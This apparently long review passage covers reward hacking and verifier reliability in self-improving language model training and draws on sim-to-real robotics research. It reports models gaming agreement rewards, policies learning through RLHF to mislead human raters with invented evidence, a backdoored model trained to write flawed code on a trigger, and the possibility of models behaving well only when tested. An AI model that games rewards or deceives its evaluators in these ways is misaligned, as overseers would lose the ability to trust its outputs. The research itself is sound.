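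The experiments varied the solver's reward, the proposer's reward, and whether programs were filtered. The solver was rewarded either for matching the program's real output or for agreement, measured as the share of 16 answers that matched its own. The proposer received a higher reward for tasks the solver got wrong, judged against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. The filter, when switched on, admitted a program to training only if it ran successfully and printed the same output twice.

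They repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language with 15 operations, in which every valid program gives exactly one whole number. Accuracy after training, in per cent, was:

| Filter | Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Matching real output | 71 | 61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
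| Off | Real output | Matching real output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Matching real output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

Before training, the model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language. With the filter on, even a solver that was never given the right answer did nearly as well as one that was. Every Python run collapsed when the filter was off.

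The collapse had two causes. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer 16 times, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, their reward was close to its maximum and their accuracy close to zero. Solvers rewarded for matching the real output failed because the proposer wrote programs that printed something different on each run, so there was no stable answer to learn.

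Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is sufficient without the filter, but the results in their table support this only for Python. In the artificial language, solvers rewarded for the real output stayed close to their starting performance without the filter, because every task already had a definite answer. The filter also provides outside truth, since somebody has to run each program, but it does so once per task instead of once per answer. Agreement probably worked as a reward after filtering because correct attempts at a question with one right answer all agree, while wrong ones tend to differ.

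They also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". When the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, a grounded proposer, judged by real outputs, made training collapse faster than one judged by its own claims. They attribute this to the grounded proposer writing cleaner tasks, on which the solver could more easily learn to agree with itself. But in the artificial language, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 38% and the other at 18%, so the paradox may not be general.

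The filter did not have to leak much before it stopped working. Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of the failed programs through, using the version in which neither role's reward depended on real outputs:

| Share of failed programs admitted | Accuracy in Python |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

The gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks gave an earlier warning. It rose from 0.16 to 0.44 with a leak of only 5%, when accuracy on the separate test had hardly changed. A broader test that mixed several kinds of problem gave a much later warning, and the score on it was still slightly above the starting level with a leak of 40%.

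The exact threshold is uncertain. In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 500, accuracy had fallen to 48%, compared with 69% for a strict filter. A leak of the same size from the beginning had barely reduced accuracy.

Even with a strict filter, the model stopped improving once the solver had worked through the tasks already in the pool. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new tasks were entering it. Loosening the filter didn't help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside.

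Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysEvolve*, found that partial credit can also ruin the choice of tasks. Their model proposed small physical scenes, a physics simulator worked out what would happen, and the model answered questions about the result. A common way to choose tasks of the right difficulty is to favour those with the highest value of

$$1 - 2\,|a - 0.5|$$

where $a$ is the solver's average reward. The value is highest for tasks that the solver gets right half the time. In an early version, numerical answers earned partial credit for being close. If every answer to a task is wrong but earns half credit, $a$ is 0.5 and the task looks ideal, whereas exact marking would give it a value of zero. The reward rose steadily in this version while the share of exactly correct answers stayed near zero.

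Hu and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions with one right answer and discarded any whose outcome was too close to call. The model improved by 24 points on one type of question about cloth, fluids and other soft materials, although it was trained only on rigid objects. The reported gains on questions about real videos were about 2.5 and 2.3 points. The simulator cannot become more lenient during training, but it still has a reality gap.

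### Freezing the verifier

An engineer could freeze the verifier to stop it from growing more lenient, but it might then fall behind the policy. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, using mathematics problems without an answer key. Their model attempts each problem many times and counts how often each answer appears. If at least 60% of attempts agree, the most common answer counts as correct and trains both the policy and the verifier. If between 40% and 60% agree, it trains only the policy. If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier substitutes the most common answers back into the problem and chooses among those that pass. If none passes, the problem is skipped.

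Over six benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model scored as follows, in per cent:

| Training | Correct at one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 63.3 |
| Majority vote on every problem | 32.7 | 51.3 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 42.5 | 70.0 |
| Correct answers supplied | 45.6 | 70.2 |

Joint training without labels can work almost as well as training with them. Training on plain majority votes barely helped and left the model less able to find rare correct solutions. Late in training, only about 40% of the majority-vote rewards were accurate, compared with over 80% for joint training.

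When Li and colleagues froze the verifier, its error rate rose above 35% as the policy began producing kinds of answers that the verifier had never judged. The policy's accuracy on a single attempt at problems from a 2025 mathematics competition was 9.8%, compared with 18.2% when both models were updated. The competition has only 30 problems, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the policy also did worse on the other benchmarks they compared.

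Like any majority vote, this method fails if the model consistently makes the same mistake. It also can't start with essays or advice, because no two responses match and so there is no majority answer.

A frozen verifier does less harm if it has no control over the reward. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses a frozen verifier to criticise the policy's solution, which the policy then revises. The reward depends on whether the final answer matches the answer key, so the policy earns no reward from the verifier's mistaken praise. Ordinary training on the answer key had already stopped helping this policy. After training with criticism, its first-attempt accuracy on hard problems, before it received any criticism, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%.

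### Verifiers anchored in checkable tasks

Wu and Raghunathan had trained that verifier using known solutions. A model that cannot find the flaw in a wrong solution often can if it also sees a correct one, because it only has to compare the two. They used the model with the correct solution as a teacher, and trained the same model to give similar verdicts and criticism without seeing that solution. They separately rewarded it for correctly judging whether the answer was right.

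Results with an untrained verifier show why the verifier needed training. As the policy revised its work over many rounds, the verifier's scores rose while accuracy stayed flat. Neither model was being trained, but revising an answer until a judge approves it is also a form of optimisation. With the trained verifier, accuracy on hard mathematics problems reached 27.4% after 20 rounds, compared with 17.8% for a model four times as large without a verifier.

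The method also worked on science questions. On the hardest of them, accuracy was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with a trained one. Wu and Raghunathan repeated the whole method for science, including the use of reference solutions, so the result doesn't show that a verifier trained on mathematics can judge science.

DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model that writes mathematical proofs, addresses a harder case. An answer key is not enough to grade a proof, because a proof can reach the right conclusion by bad reasoning. The verifier therefore learns from grades given by experts. A second model, the meta-verifier, checks whether the flaws the verifier points out are real. Without this check, the verifier could correctly give a bad proof a low mark but cite flaws that aren't there.

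Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar arrangement with GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier, and it had little effect. They did not use DeepSeek's own meta-verifier, which had learned from human feedback, so their result isn't a fair test of the original. It does suggest that adding another capable model to check the verifier is not enough by itself.

The training of Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, extends anchoring to tasks without checkable answers. The model acts as its own critic, judging its responses to open-ended requests by written criteria. During training, the critic keeps learning from tasks whose results can be checked, because the developers expect better judgement on those tasks to improve its judgement on open-ended ones.

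Labels on checkable tasks penalise leniency only on those tasks. Suppose half of a model's training tasks are checkable and half are open-ended, and it approves 60% of its own responses on each half. If it starts approving every open-ended response, its average score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and it makes no additional mistakes on labelled examples. A language model can easily tell a mathematics problem from a request for a poem, so it can apply a different standard to each. Anchoring the model with labels on checkable tasks therefore protects the open-ended half only if leniency is a general habit that training strengthens or weakens on all tasks at once.

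Existing experiments provide little direct evidence on whether anchoring a verifier on one kind of task helps on another. Dash and colleagues anchored their verifier with labelled checklist items and then used it on more checklist items. *Cooper* used a rule-based checker, and Rentschler and Roberts showed their judge correct answers, but both stayed within mathematics. In the closest thing to a test on a different kind of task, Beigi and colleagues' Auditor, trained on flattery or length, was little better than chance on exploits in code.

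Some skills should carry over more easily than others. Many open-ended tasks have checkable parts, such as a word limit, a sum in a business plan or a date in a biography, and a verifier that can check these in one setting can probably do so in another. Judging whether a plan is wise or a poem is moving has no counterpart in arithmetic or unit tests. A policy trained on both kinds of judgement could therefore get the dates right and still exploit flaws in how the verifier judges quality. To test this, researchers could anchor a verifier in checkable tasks, train a policy against it on open-ended ones, and periodically have people compare the policy's new responses with those it wrote at the start.

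## What counts as reality for a language model

Asking people to compare responses is a good test only if they can tell which response is better. Roboticists can often avoid this problem by taking a measurement. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, counted a robot's trip as successful if it stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal. They tracked the robot with a laser scanner, which they checked 45 times with a measuring tape. Its average error was about 7 centimetres, small enough for this purpose. Experiments on language models seldom have an equivalent measurement, and usually check the training judge against a second judge, which may make some of the same mistakes.

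### Five substitutes for ground truth

The table lists the usual substitutes, starting with the least independent of the training judge:

| Reference | Example | What it has in common with the training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model trained on the same comparisons | Eisenstein and colleagues' check on their ensembles | The training data, including what they leave out |
| Gold reward model | Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model | It supplied the judge's training labels |
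| Benchmark graded by another language model | Yang and colleagues' use of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A similar kind of network, probably trained on similar text |
| Human raters | The annotators who checked Bukharin and colleagues' attacks | Weaknesses that the judge learned by imitating people |
| Rule-based check kept out of training | The hidden tests in Jiang and colleagues' coding experiment | Little, unless the same rules also provide the reward |

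A check can be independent of the judge and still be inaccurate, like a coin toss. Rule-based checks can also be badly wrong. For example, the checker that Hong and colleagues used for mathematics rejected more than a third of the correct solutions.

A reference can also lose its independence, as happened when the same model graded Dynalize's conversations and wrote the penalties. Hidden tests become less independent each time an engineer uses them to choose between training runs.

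### What a gold reward model leaves out

In experiments with a gold reward model, the gold score is the truth by definition. This gives researchers a cheap and consistent supply of labels, but the gold model is itself an imperfect predictor of human opinion. Let $V$ be a response's true quality, $g$ the gold model's error and $e$ the extra error of the training judge. The training judge learns from the gold model's labels, so it tends to copy $g$:

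$$G = V + g, \qquad S = V + g + e$$

Here $G$ is the gold score and $S$ is the training judge's score. The experiment measures $S - G$, which is only $e$. But optimising $S$ also favours responses with a large $g$, and the experiment counts that part of the error as real quality.

Suppose $V$, $g$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The winner among 1,000 candidates averages 5.6 under the training judge and 3.7 under the gold model, while its true quality averages 1.9. The gold score removes some of the overestimate but is still twice the real improvement. If $g$ includes a rare flaw like the one in the earlier example, true quality could fall while the gold score rises.

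The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found does not come only from using a gold model. Ibarz and colleagues found similar collapses with real game scores, as did Hong and colleagues with known mathematics answers. The exact position of the peak is less certain because it depends on the pair of models used.

### A second simulator in place of the robot

Swarm roboticists have compared real robots with a similar substitute called a pseudo-reality, a simulator that scores finished controllers but differs from the one used to design them. Ligot and Birattari, in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, designed controllers in one simulator and scored them in another that was no more complex. Performance still dropped, much as it had on real robots in earlier work. A controller overfitted to one simulator can fail in any other, though roboticists commonly blame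 such drops on reality being more complex than the simulator.

A policy trained against one reward model may score worse under a second, the gold model, even if the gold model is no better at recognising good responses. A falling gold score is therefore evidence that the policy has overfitted to its training judge, but not that the gold model is right.

Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, then tested how well a pseudo-reality predicts real results. They collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 18 design methods and 45 missions for e-puck robots. For each controller, they compared the real performance $\theta$ with a simulated prediction $\bar\theta$, using

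$$\text{error} = \left(\frac{\bar\theta - \theta}{\theta}\right)^2$$

An error of 1 means that the prediction missed by as much as the real performance itself. The second simulator was a single pseudo-reality that they had earlier picked by hand:

| Measure | Simulator used for design | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, all controllers | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Median error, neural networks | almost 26 | 1.0 |
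| Median error, modular controllers | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Picked the better of two controllers | 47% | 54% |
| The same, for two controllers of one family | 45% | 46% |
| The same, for controllers of different families | 51% | 67% |

The families are neural networks, modular controllers and controllers written by people. The second simulator was much better at showing that the networks would do worse than expected on real robots, and it could often tell a network from a more reliable kind of controller. Within a family, it was no better than chance at picking the better controller. Most controllers had only one run on real robots, so luck must explain some of the wrong rankings. Scoring each controller in 30 or 50 randomly drawn simulators did not help further, and picked the better controller 53% of the time.

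The second simulator had predicted failures well because the controllers were not optimised against it, not because it was more realistic. It lost this advantage once controllers were optimised against it too. Ligot and Birattari showed this by designing 80 new controllers, half in each simulator, and running them on 20 real robots. Networks designed in the original simulator lost 81% of their simulated performance, and those designed in the second lost 86%. For modular controllers, the losses were 29% and 25%.

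A gold reward model is useful for the same reason, and would lose its value in the same way if a policy were trained against it. The swarm results also suggest caution about using a second judge for fine distinctions. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* uses a pseudo-reality to compare modular methods, on the grounds that the size of the performance drop indicates how reliably a controller will transfer. These methods belong to one family, and the larger test found the least support for comparisons within a family. But the comparison averages over ten controllers per method, which should make it more reliable than a choice between two individual controllers.

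### How closely simulated scores follow real ones

Instead of trusting a simulator in advance, researchers can run a set of policies in both simulation and reality and see whether the scores agree. Kadian and colleagues proposed the sim-to-real correlation coefficient for this purpose. If policy $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, it is the ordinary correlation

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

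where the bars denote averages over the policies. A value near 1 means that policies with higher simulated scores also do better in reality. A value near 0 means that simulated scores say little about which policy to choose.

The researchers scanned a laboratory room in three dimensions to build a matching simulation, then ran nine navigation policies in both. The real trials took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute. With the settings from a 2019 navigation competition, the coefficient for success was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

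One cause was the wall-sliding exploit mentioned at the beginning. When an agent slid along an obstacle, the simulator recorded its path as a straight line, even if that line passed through a wall. Agents could therefore earn credit for routes shorter than any real route. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings and found that switching off both sliding and simulated motor noise worked best. The coefficient rose to 0.844, and from 0.603 to 0.875 for a measure that also rewards short routes. Of the 36 pairs, the number ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five.

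The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the researchers tuned the simulator on the same nine policies they used to measure it. Even without that problem, a coefficient of 0.844 from nine policies is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.97.

Scores from some recent simulators correlate very highly with real-robot results. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a learned video simulator and GPT-4o to judge success, and its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-robot results. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), the correlation was 0.96 for picking up objects, but results for opening and closing things were more uncertain.

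Other comparisons are less encouraging. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies in three simulators and found average correlations with real-world results of 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. One simulator ranked the policies perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when they changed the lighting or blurred the images. A single average can therefore hide conditions in which a simulator is useless for ranking policies.

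A high coefficient also doesn't mean that the scores are accurate. If a simulator adds 30 points to every policy's success rate, the coefficient is still 1. More importantly for training, the coefficient describes the policies in the sample, not those that optimisation would produce. Yin and colleagues' world model evaluated ordinary policies well, but prolonged training inside it could make a policy worse.

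*A Practical Recipe* found a milder version of this effect. Training the policies briefly on demonstrations from the best simulator made that simulator's scores more predictive, and ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the pattern of failures in simulation matched reality less well than with no extra training, which the researchers attribute to the policies overfitting to the simulator. Similarly, a reward model or automatic benchmark that ranks today's language models well may stop doing so once developers train against it.

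### When people are the judge

Human raters come fourth in the ranking because a reward model learns to predict people's choices, including their mistakes. A policy that exploits the reward model may therefore fool people as well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks with known answers so they could check the raters' judgments.

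In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. The policies were 7-billion-parameter models. For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from a public site for comparing chatbots and one on people's assessments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human assessments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

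This substitute was based on a pilot study in which people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Its verdicts correlated with a person's at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. The full set of tests correlated at only 0.49.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students, trained them, and paid them more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and did not know whether an output came from before or after training. The results were as follows, in per cent:

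| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. Anyone using approval as ground truth would have concluded that the policies had improved. In one reading experiment, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

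The evaluators used the full three minutes on reading and slightly more time than before on programs, so they were not putting in less effort. Before training, a model might defend one answer and then drift into defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of those tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

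A control run suggests that the reward was the cause. When the researchers rewarded correct answers, or programs that passed all the tests, correctness improved and the policies misled people much less.

The three-minute limit matters because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, and reading one in that time would require more than 1,200 words a minute. The reading results therefore apply to people who cannot check the whole source. That is realistic for much preference data, but the results are weaker evidence about experts who have hours to check. Wen and colleagues leave open how people with more or less skill would do, and whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit.

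Bukharin and colleagues' annotators later did much better at recognising attacks on reward models. But those attacks were crude, and the attacker was not rewarded for writing responses that would convince a person. People are a much safer reference for errors they can see at a glance.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of detector had separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger. It did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment. A model deliberately trained to mislead is another kind of substitute for reality, and here the results on it were a poor guide to the real case.

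### How far the comparison with robots holds

Engineers know many of the ways a physics simulator can be wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues sort these errors into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design, and engineers can often test one component at a time. In an assembly task that Wong and colleagues describe, modelling the timing of the robot's movements more realistically raised the real-world success rate from zero to 50%. A reward model has no separate component for tact or medical accuracy that an engineer could adjust.

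Some errors of language judges are predictable. Many have given answers too high a score because they were long, flattering or began with a stock phrase, so engineers can test for these errors in advance. Some errors in robotics, however, are hard to describe. When a robot works near people, simulators usually represent them as simple agents with preset movements, and a policy can exploit the difference between these agents and real people. Modelling people is the harder problem, whether the policy controls a robot or writes text.

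A second difference is that a robot trial gives an undisputed answer when it measures a distance, but the result of a household task is more open to dispute. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, give the example of putting a coffee pot on a stove, where someone must decide whether the pot has to be upright and stable as well as on the burner. They cite a benchmark on which the best of 13 automatic detectors judged robot outcomes with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. In another analysis, about a quarter of the failed attempts involved a success rule that the instruction either didn't mention or contradicted.

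People can still judge robot trials far more reliably than Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged arguments. In one protocol the survey describes, people graded real trials with a rubric, and a second check of 27% of the trials found a discrepancy of only 2.31% in the success rate.

For some language tasks, success can be measured at least as reliably as the distance a robot travels. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so the only remaining question is whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Tests of code are weaker, because a program can pass 34 tests and fail a thirty-fifth, but their results don't depend on how convincing the code looks. The lessons from robotics should carry over well to these tasks, but they carry over less well to counselling or fiction, where even careful readers may disagree about what is good.

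Evaluators also change over time. Companies update or withdraw the models that grade benchmarks, and human raters get tired, learn or change their standards. The same score may therefore mean something different this year than it did last year. Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping a fixed copy of a grading model and by mixing old responses into each new batch to see whether the old responses' ratings have shifted. Robots change too, since their parts wear and their batteries age.

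Change can even help, because people who notice an exploit can start marking it down.

The last difference is that the small network that drove a Khepera could react to its simulator's errors but not reason about them, whereas a capable language model may be able to predict what an evaluator will check. It could then work out an exploit instead of finding one by chance, or behave well only when it recognises a test. The second possibility would undermine every substitute in the table, because good results on a check would no longer indicate good behaviour elsewhere.

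Wen and colleagues suggest that their programming policy may have learned to predict people's tests, since its wrong programs passed tests that were not used in training. A simpler possible explanation is that rewarding programs for passing the two simplest tests favours code that works on simple inputs, which are also what people mostly use in their tests. The policy could benefit from this without any representation of the evaluators.

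This difference between the fields is shrinking, because language models now write programs that control robots. The survey of these systems records whether each benchmark lets the model see or query its judge. Some benchmarks hide the rules for success from the model, and one never returns the verdict. This secrecy works only while the model cannot predict the rules. Checking the outcome directly depends less on secrecy. For example, a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, even when its workings are not secret. If a person instead runs three tests that the model can predict, the model needs to pass only those three.
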